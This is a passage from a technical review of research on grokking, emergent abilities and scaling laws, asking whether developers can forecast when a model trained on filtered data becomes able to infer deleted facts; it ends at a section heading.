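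The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps, or more than a thousand passes through the data. The ability came late, but it was not very abrupt, because accuracy kept improving through much of that stretch.

The speed depended on φ, the ratio of inferred facts in the training data to atomic facts used in combinations. At φ = 7.2, the model needed the long extra training. At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping φ fixed made no real difference, so the researchers concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than its size. But each atomic fact in this set-up can begin only about 19 combinations, so φ = 18 means training on about 95% of the possible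 combinations. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of this coverage, and real text surely covers a far smaller share of the possible combinations.

The researchers explain the delay by the number of facts that each method has to store. A memorising circuit stores every inferred fact separately. A generalising circuit finds Michelle in its lower layers and then looks up her birth year in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each atomic fact. With N atomic facts in use,

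memorising: (1 + φ)N facts  generalising: at most 2N facts

At φ = 7.2 and N = 38,000, the memorising circuit has to store about 312,000 facts, while the generalising circuit stores at most 76,000. The memorising circuit forms first because it is easier to find, but weight decay slowly favours the generalising circuit because it stores less. Consistent with this account, stronger weight decay sped up the change. As φ falls toward 1, the generalising circuit loses most of its advantage.

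The first step was already in place when grokking began. The researchers could read the middle entity (Michelle, in the example) from the fifth layer's activations throughout. When they replaced those activations with ones from a different question, the final answer rarely changed at first, so the model was hardly using the middle entity. The replacement's effect on the answer grew smoothly during grokking as the second step formed.

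### Why some facts combine and others do not

Wang and colleagues had set aside 5% of the atomic facts, which the model learned individually but never saw combined. Even after two million training steps, it could not combine them at all. They argue that training doesn't lead the model to store a second copy of a fact in its upper layers unless some example uses that fact as the second step of an inference. When they made the upper and lower halves of the model share parameters, so that one copy could serve both steps, the model slowly learned to combine these facts too. The location of the copies is probably only part of the problem in pretrained models, since Balesni and colleagues forced the second facts into higher layers and their models still failed.

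Comparison was easier than composition. The model learned attributes such as people's ages and had to identify the younger of two people. It again needed long training, but it then succeeded even with facts that hadn't appeared in any comparison during training. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so it needs to store each age only once.

A harder version of this task comes close to inductive out-of-context reasoning. The training data left out some people's ages and gave only about 50 comparisons between each of them and people whose ages it included. After grokking, the model correctly compared two people with missing ages 99.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. It could also state most of the missing ages without having been trained to, and this ability grew gradually during grokking. However, the conditions were very favourable, because there were only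 20 possible ages, dozens of clues for each missing age and no irrelevant text.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, extended the composition experiment by testing the two steps separately. Their model first memorised its training examples, then learned to combine facts it had seen in other combinations. Much later, it could also do the first step with a fact it had only seen alone, but it never learned to do the second step with one.

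| First fact seen in | Second fact seen in | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations | Combinations | Succeeds in the second stage |
| Isolation only | Combinations | Succeeds in the third stage |
| Combinations | Isolation only | Fails |
| Isolation only | Isolation only | Fails |

A transformer reads from left to right, so its activations after "Barack's wife" are the same whether or not a question about her birth follows. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first step of the combined question, but not the second. This was not always enough for the third stage, which appeared when at least 80% of the atomic facts occurred in combinations but not when only half did.

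Ye and colleagues tested the second step by removing certain facts from that position in every training question. The model then failed every question that needed those facts as the second step, although it could still recall them and use them as a first step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit in natural language. Their models recalled individual facts with 97% accuracy but could combine facts only about people who had appeared in combined contexts during pretraining. The researchers tried nine ways of augmenting the data, and none extended the ability to anyone else.

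These limits would help a developer who filters training data. A harmless-looking fact that appears only in isolation may be of little use to a model that has to combine it with another fact without writing anything down. But the model inferred the missing ages without ever seeing them stated, which suggests that removing a fact from the data may not stop a model from inferring it. A forecast that covers only composition would probably make filtering look safer than it is.

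### Does grokking happen in ordinary pretraining?

Pretraining differs from all these experiments because the model sees most documents about once, so it has little chance to memorise a small dataset and then go over it a thousand more times. A single pass can still repeat a popular fact many times, though, because the fact appears in different documents. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, presents implicit multi-hop reasoning as an ability that models acquire through grokking. This claim is well supported for models trained on invented facts, but much less so for pretraining.

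Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They counted a training text as memorised from the point where the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint and then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist subject.

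In one study, benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised a good deal of related text, and this took more text for mathematics and code than for common sense. The improvements did not all come at once. Different groups of texts reached low loss at different times, and the later groups tended to have longer delays before the matching test questions improved. The researchers call this local grokking.

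This is decent evidence of a delay, but weak evidence of a jump. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly. Any group chosen this way will show a steep rise in accuracy at that checkpoint, whatever the cause. Low loss on a text the model has seen only once may also come from good prediction rather than memorisation, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that the fine-tuning in Li's study makes it unclear how much of the pattern comes from pretraining, and that the study has no proper split between training and test examples.

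Muckatira and colleagues built such a split for grammar. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text, and tested whether the models gave a higher probability to a correct sentence ("Paula references Robert") than to an incorrect one ("Paula reference Robert"). For each pair, they searched the training text for the phrase that contained the difference, such as "Paula references". Pairs whose phrase appeared word for word went into the exposed group, and the rest went into the unexposed group. The 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on the exposed group 100 to 900 steps before it did on the unexposed group, out of 2,000 training steps. Random splits of the same size did not produce this lag. The other two model sizes generally showed the lag too.

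A lag of a few hundred steps is tiny compared with the thousandfold delay in modular division, and with a checkpoint only every 100 steps, the shortest lags span a single interval between measurements. The five grammatical patterns were also selected from 67. The researchers excluded 19 that the models learned too early and 27 that they never learned well, and finally dropped one that showed no lag. At least some grammatical patterns therefore generalise with a delay in pretraining, but the study did not test whether models combine facts in this way.

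In both studies, the overall training loss was a poor guide to when individual abilities appear. In the grammar experiment, it fell smoothly while performance on different patterns improved at different times. A developer who watched only the overall loss would not see an individual ability appear.

### From training time to model size

A forecast of the failure point of filtering is about scale, whereas a grokking curve follows one model over time. The two would be connected if larger models generalise after fewer steps. Let t_gen(P) be the number of steps that a model with P parameters needs to generalise, and suppose it shrinks in proportion to P^(−b). Suppose also that accuracy depends only on how long training has lasted relative to t_gen. Then models that all train for T steps end with an accuracy of

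A(P) = G(T / t_gen(P)) = G(T Pᵇ / c)

where G is the accuracy curve over training time and c is a constant. A steep rise over time then becomes a steep rise over model size. Small models would stop before the rise and large ones after it.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured b ≈ 1.11 for small transformers on modular division. In the original division experiment, the rise took roughly a tenfold increase in steps. Together, these numbers imply that the same rise would take about an eightfold increase in parameters (10^(1/1.11)). This calculation is only an illustration because it mixes two set-ups, but a developer whose next model has ten times as many parameters could see the ability go from nearly absent to nearly perfect between the two models.

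Some evidence suggests that the first condition, that larger models learn in fewer steps, also holds for combining facts. Wang and colleagues repeated the composition experiment with larger models and found that they needed fewer steps, but the results were otherwise the same. The larger models still needed enough inferred facts in the training data, and they still could not combine facts seen only in isolation. This suggests that increasing a model's size can make an ability appear earlier in training without extending it to new kinds of facts. A forecast based on compute alone would also leave out the effect of adding many examples of combined facts to the data.

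The second condition is that all the relevant facts become usable at about the same model size, which is probably false for a broad ability. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, the more often a fact had appeared as a second step, the earlier the model could use it that way. Real facts differ enormously in how often they appear, which is another reason the average could rise slowly even if each fact became usable abruptly. A slow rise would reassure someone forecasting a general benchmark score, but a developer who has deleted a few specific facts has to worry about when those facts become inferable.

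Finally, grokking would have to separate models that have the ability from models that lack it, and in Song and Ye's experiments it did not. Among the models large enough to learn modular division, the smaller ones generalised without delay. The larger ones memorised first and generalised later, because memorising speeds up with size even more than generalising does. Both groups reached nearly perfect accuracy, and only the smallest models failed within the training budget. For addition or division modulo 113, random answers to half the equations take up about 43,000 bits, which a model of this type needs about 55,000 parameters to store. The smallest models that succeeded had slightly fewer parameters than that. The size threshold for learning the task therefore came from capacity, and it was well below the sizes at which grokking began.

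Jumps between model sizes therefore need evidence of their own, and researchers disagree about whether the reported cases of emergent abilities are real.

### Could internal measures give a warning?

In the modular addition network, restricted loss began to fall about 8,000 epochs before the loss on new pairs did. Nobody could have used this as a warning at the time, because the researchers needed the finished network to find the five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes working from a finished network as the usual procedure for progress measures. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come, even with measures that rise steadily beforehand.

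Some measures do not require a finished circuit. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Li and colleagues recorded which experts each text used. After the model had memorised a set of texts, different texts passed through more similar sequences of experts, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy (above 0.92 in absolute value), while training loss correlated much less strongly. But the researchers calculated these correlations from only the few checkpoints after accuracy had begun to rise steadily, and with so few checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily will correlate. The measures may help a developer track an improvement that is already under way, but nobody has shown that they can be used to predict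 one.

A measure can also give a false alarm. Ye and colleagues could read the middle entity of a multi-hop question from the model's activations 92% of the time in the first stage, when the model was still only memorising. They had more success measuring clustering, which is how similar the activations for one middle entity are across different questions. In their eight-layer model, clustering rose together with accuracy on new combinations.

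Forecasts based on learning speeds look more promising, at least for arithmetic. Song and Ye measured how long models of different sizes took to memorise random answers and how long they took to generalise on modular division. The size at which the two times crossed predicted where grokking began fairly well, though it was about 48% too high. They then extrapolated from moduli up to 139 and predicted that beyond about 168, no model of any size would grok consistently. This was roughly right, with five exceptions between 173 and 191 and none at 193, 197 or 199. However, the method must be recalibrated for every task and training set-up, and they have not tried it on natural language.

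To get a warning that a larger model will have the ability, a developer would have to detect it partly formed in smaller models that have finished training. But a smaller model differs from an earlier stage of a larger one, and the order of events can change with size. When Ye and colleagues repeated their experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, clustering levelled off early and accuracy on new combinations came later, because the model still had to learn the second step. A developer using a threshold calibrated on the smaller model would have concluded too soon that the ability had appeared.

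## Are sudden jumps with scale real, or produced by the way they are measured?

Some sudden jumps are real, and others come from the way they are measured. Many reported jumps occur under scoring rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer, and they turn into steady improvement when researchers score the same answers more finely. But even under finer scores, some abilities stay at the level of guessing before they improve, and two training runs of the same size can produce one model with an ability and one without it. None of these experiments measured how well models infer latent facts, so they provide only indirect evidence about data filtering.

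### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As training compute increases, performance on tasks that test such an ability stays close to random guessing up to some critical scale, then rises well above it. The paper concludes that extrapolating from smaller models alone could not predict these abilities.

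"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples from earlier work. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10²² FLOP but much better at 3–5 × 10²³. Because those two points are at least thirtyfold apart in compute, they give little evidence of how steeply scores rose between them.

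A flat curve can also mislead. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the redesign they had suggested, which showed that the earlier models had been too small.

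Wei and colleagues also raised the main objection to their own claim, which is that steady improvement in the parts of a long answer can look like a sudden jump if the answer counts only when every part is right. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. They did not think this kind of scoring explained every jump, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also could not predict from the loss at what scale the score would rise.

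### How smooth progress can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this objection into a mathematical model. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with α < 0

The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss). If an answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, the probability of getting all of them right is

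accuracy ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L = e^(−L · loss(N))

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Probability p that each token is right | All five right (p⁵) | Expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Suppose a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with independent probability p, and the answer counts as correct only if every token is right. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the accuracy, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42, though the expected number of wrong tokens falls by one in both cases. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. With 20 tokens, even p = 0.9 gives an accuracy of only 12%.

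Real errors are not independent, but the formula does not strictly need them to be. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) defines q as the chance of getting a step right given that all earlier steps were right. If q is the same at every step, an r-step task succeeds with probability q^r.

Small tests make the curve look even more abrupt. At p = 0.3, the five-token accuracy is about 0.24%, so a model would usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to lack the ability.

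Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether measurement produces the jumps, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with size, but the same outputs improved smoothly when the researchers instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

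They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the 2022 examples. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and most of its 39 main measures showed no emergence at all, so the 92% figure can't be explained by nearly every task using those two rules. With so many tasks, measures and model families, a few curves will also look like jumps by chance. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in image models, which nobody had described as having emergent abilities, by counting an answer as correct only if the model classified several images in a row correctly.

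This is strong evidence that scoring caused many of the reported jumps. It does not prove that every ability improves smoothly, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly did not claim that. A magazine-style article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went much further with the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments cannot support that claim, because the researchers re-scored existing models and did not forecast how new ones would perform.

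### The same effect in implicit inference

The coin task from *Connecting the Dots* can illustrate how this might work for latent facts. The numbers below are a calculation, not a measurement of any model. Each flip of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives, on average,

0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026 nats

of evidence that its bias is 0.8 and not 0.7. A nat is a unit of evidence, and each one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After 122 flips, the total is about 3.1 nats, or odds of 23 to 1, so a perfect learner that began with no preference would be 96% confident. (This is for an average set of flips. Some sets are misleading, so the overall reliability is still about 90%.)

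Suppose a model uses only a share f of the evidence. Its confidence in the right answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−3.1f)). If a task requires five such facts at once, and the model is right about each as often as its confidence suggests, its chance of getting all five right is that confidence raised to the fifth power.

| Share of the evidence used | One fact right | All five facts right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 6% |
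| 50% | 83% | 39% |
| 100% | 96% | 81% |

Guessing gets all five facts right 3% of the time, so a tester who scored only complete sets could easily dismiss a model's 6% as noise, even though the model would be extracting some information about every fact. We don't know whether larger models really use a steadily growing share of the evidence, and the five facts might not be independent.

Most missing facts also have far more than two possible answers, which can make even a single fact appear suddenly. Suppose that 1,000 answers are equally likely at first. If the evidence favors the right answer over each of the others by 3.5 nats, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.1% to only 3%. At 6.9 nats it is 50%, and at 10.4 nats it is 97%. The three steps add about equal amounts of evidence, but nearly all of the rise in probability comes after the first. A tester who tracked the logarithm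 of the probability would see progress much earlier, because at 3.5 nats the logarithm has already covered half the distance from guessing to certainty.

### When all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate

A score that requires every part to be right may still be the one that matters. If a dangerous procedure has five essential steps, someone who gets only four correct steps from a model has a procedure that does not work. The chance of success is p⁵, where p is the chance of getting each step right, so a sharp rise in p⁵ is a sharp rise in risk. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people care about.

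A developer should not assume that harm always follows the p⁵ curve, though, because users differ. A user who already knows two of the five steps needs only three from the model, which at p = 0.7 raises the chance of success from 17% to 34%. If a user can check each answer and try again, ten independent attempts would raise a 17% chance to 84%. The 84% figure is probably too high when the model has to infer a missing fact, because a model that has inferred it wrongly is likely to repeat the mistake.

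### Finer scores do not always help

Some of the same researchers later found that a continuous score can also be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the log probability that a model gave the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this log probability correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options listed in the question, the share fell to 40%.

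Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the right option a probability of 2% and the only wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 6%. The right option's probability has doubled, but the larger model chooses the wrong one. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, also depends on the wrong options, so using it instead of accuracy did not solve the problem. In the 2023 paper, the Brier score had made the LaMDA models' apparent jumps disappear, so a smoother curve is not necessarily easier to predict.

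The best-known evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted performance on twelve benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. This helps explain why the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA could beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU.

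On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in each language. Du and colleagues describe such an ability as zero above a loss threshold η and as a rising function below it. When the amount of training data is fixed, the loss follows a scaling law of the form

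L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no model of any size could avoid, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smooth loss curve can therefore produce a sharp threshold in model size. A forecaster who knew η could calculate that size, but researchers find η only by training models that cross it. The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. For example, if α is 0.1, overestimating η − L∞ by 10% leads the forecaster to underestimate the required size by a factor of about 2.6.

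Researchers disagree partly about how to read continuous scores. Du and colleagues also measured the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval, where lower is better, and it did improve before the threshold. But assigning a probability of 25% to each of the four options on every question scores 0.75, and the models did not beat that until their loss was below about 2.2. A model that improves from 0.9 to 0.75 may only have stopped being confident in wrong answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that on this view even a continuous curve changes in an important way where it crosses the level of guessing.

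Du's evidence supports a bend in the curve better than a jump, since performance rose gradually after the threshold. The researchers tested continuous scores only on the two exams. The mathematics problems required a full written solution and an exact final answer, so the threshold on those problems may come from the p^L effect. The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so another developer could not simply adopt it.

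### Luck between training runs

Researchers usually train one model at each size, which hides how much the result depends on chance. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. They trained the models on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

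At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the worst loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

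There was also a real threshold, but it came earlier than a single series of models would usually suggest. Successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, in models with three layers, although most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Models may therefore be able to learn something at a much smaller size than the one at which they usually learn it.

This matters for testing small models. Suppose a small model has a 10% chance of learning to infer a certain fact. A developer who trains one such model will probably see nothing, and even five runs have only a 41% chance of including a success. Raising that to 90% takes 22 runs. Developers can repeat a cheap experiment 22 times, but nobody trains a frontier model that many times, so they would have to forecast a probability that the next model will have the ability.

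Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train many large language models from scratch, so they took two existing Qwen2.5 models, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 500-million-parameter models again split into two groups, while all the 1.5-billion-parameter models did about as well as guessing or better. But the weaker group scored close to 0%, far worse than guessing, because its models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Much of the split therefore reflected differences in learning the format rather than in knowledge. This may also explain part of Du's threshold on MMLU.

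Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same kind of random variation in ordinary pretraining. They tested ten seeds of each of five Pythia models (open research models), with 14 to 410 million parameters, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. A given ability appeared at different points in training for different seeds, and in some small models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average and more reliably.

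In the runs they examined closely, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. Probability can jump like this even if the loss falls fairly smoothly, as in the example with 1,000 answers. Their evidence about the cause of the jump is stronger. A model has many attention heads, which work in parallel to determine how much each earlier token influences a prediction. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a jump into the model from just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model already had most of what it needed but was not yet using the right parts of the text.

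In a separate artificial task, where each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits, the loss on individual bits did fall in sudden steps. When the researchers steered attention toward the right bits, the model learned the task almost at once instead of after long plateaus. This is good evidence that some jumps are real changes inside a model. However, all the Pythia models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks involved finding something in the prompt. Inferring a latent fact depends on information in the parameters, and we don't yet know whether it has a similar bottleneck.

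### How small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

Sudden gains in individual abilities are compatible with the smooth fall in average loss. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. If they are ranked from most to least useful, the share of predictions that need the k-th one is

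pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose that a model learns them in this order, and that each one reduces the loss from b to a on the predictions that need it. After n quanta, the loss still above its minimum comes from all the ones that are missing:

Lₙ − L∞ = (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with twice as many parameters learns twice as many quanta, and the loss falls smoothly as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. Each quantum is still learned all at once, but the later ones barely affect the total loss because they are useful less often. With α = 0.4, the hundredth quantum is useful about 630 times less often than the first.

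Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that works this way, with 500 sparse parity tasks, some much more common than others. Small networks learned each task abruptly, at a different size or training time, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. The pattern was less clear in Pythia models trained on real language, where the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens dropped at several. The researchers suggest that most predictions depend on more than one quantum. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any smooth curve could be the sum of enough small jumps.

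Other tests of the theory give mixed results. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and at the same time. If so, even a single quantum might not be learned suddenly.

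Researchers can find some hidden jumps by splitting up the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped individual predictions by how their loss changed during training, the groups matched the digit positions. When they also separated each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved, they could see when the model learned to carry a digit, which the ordinary loss curves did not show.

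If the quantization model is roughly right, the ability to infer one deleted fact could be a rarely useful skill (a "quantum") that appears abruptly. AI models should learn such skills late, which is somewhat reassuring. But an inference that depends on several common skills could appear much sooner than its rarity alone would lead us to expect.

### What each side establishes about prediction

The sceptics have shown that zero accuracy is poor evidence that an ability is absent. When an answer has several parts, a forecaster should measure accuracy on each part, using enough questions to detect small chances of success, and then calculate the chance of getting every part right. But a smooth trend can still give a very imprecise forecast. If the forecaster expects the chance of getting each part right to be between 85% and 95%, the predicted chance of getting the whole answer right is 44%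 to 77% for a five-part task and 4% to 36% for a 20-part task.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that scoring methods don't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reaches the same conclusion, citing sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal activity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, including the length of the words a model produced. Most of this evidence comes from small models during training, so it is weaker support for jumps between large models of different sizes.

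A real jump can still be predictable. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its parts lack, and notes that nobody has established that such properties must be sudden or hard to predict. In Zhao's addition models, for example, a single run could jump without warning, but the share of successful runs changed gradually, so a researcher with enough runs could have extrapolated that share.

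*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claimed jump should still appear when the scoring method, test questions or prompt changes, and that researchers should look for a change of mechanism behind it. Without a scaling study of inductive out-of-context reasoning to check this way, developers have no good reason to assume either a smooth rise or a sudden one. The most useful first step would be to measure the log probability of the correct answer for each hidden fact separately, in several training runs at each model size.

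## Can small models predict the scale at which a large model gains an ability?

Researchers can use small models to predict a much larger model's loss well, but they can predict its accuracy on a particular task far less reliably. This is mainly because there is no trend to extrapolate when the small models get almost every question wrong. Researchers have found several ways to get more information out of such models. In the most impressive case, they used models that scored no more than about 2% to make a good forecast for a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. But the test used maths problems that the models solved in writing, and a different experiment would be needed to show whether such forecasts also work for inferring latent facts.

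### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size and training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

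*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives the original constants as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. Putting three models into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented small model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.48 | 2.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
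| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

Hoffmann's group predicted that a smaller model trained on more data would do better than Gopher, an existing Google DeepMind model. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

If a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the formula simplifies to

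L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.155)

Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 30% of the avoidable loss.

Forecasts from small models have been wrong even about loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and they had used the same learning-rate schedule for all of them. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, so the largest models of the time had been trained on far too little text. The constants in Hoffmann's loss formula are still uncertain. The replication estimated B, the coefficient on the training-data term, at about 2,085 instead of 411, with a standard error of 1,293.

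Predicting from small models is difficult partly because they are hard to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the hyperparameters developers choose, such as how far each training step moves the parameters, matter much more in small models. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. At those rates, a researcher needs 28 tries to have a 90% chance of finding a good combination for the smaller model, and seven for the larger one.

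The same problem could easily distort a study of implicit inference. If a small model fails to infer a latent fact, the researcher may simply have trained it badly.

### Why accuracy is harder to forecast

A standard forecast of accuracy uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

accuracy = σ(a log₁₀C + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Fitting a sigmoid works reasonably well once some models are on the rising part of the curve. Before that, the data hardly constrain the fit. Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP gets one question right out of 200, and a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP gets two right. The sigmoid through these points predicts an accuracy of 8% at 10²³ FLOP. If the second model had got four right, perhaps through two lucky guesses, the prediction would be 58%.

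Even with plenty of data, many tasks do not follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorts 46 tasks from an earlier study by how accuracy changed as pretraining loss fell. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too noisily to show a curve, or had no trend.

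The 39% figure applies to one collection of tasks and models. It also depends on the researchers' definition of predictable, which required a straight line after a simple transformation. They classed tasks with an S-shaped jump as irregular, though a forecaster who expects a sigmoid might be able to predict some of them. They also found that the trend on the same task can differ between studies, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to reuse a published curve. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used some of the same training data. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options.

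The relation between loss and accuracy also depends on the training data. Models trained on one collection looked better at answering questions about a passage when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but models trained on a different collection looked better when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues, in the 2026 study of small models, rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they were trained on the same data. Because filtering changes the data, a developer can't safely apply the relation found in ordinary models to models trained on filtered text, and would have to train a model ladder (a series of models trained by one recipe at increasing compute) on that text.

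### Getting a signal from models that fail

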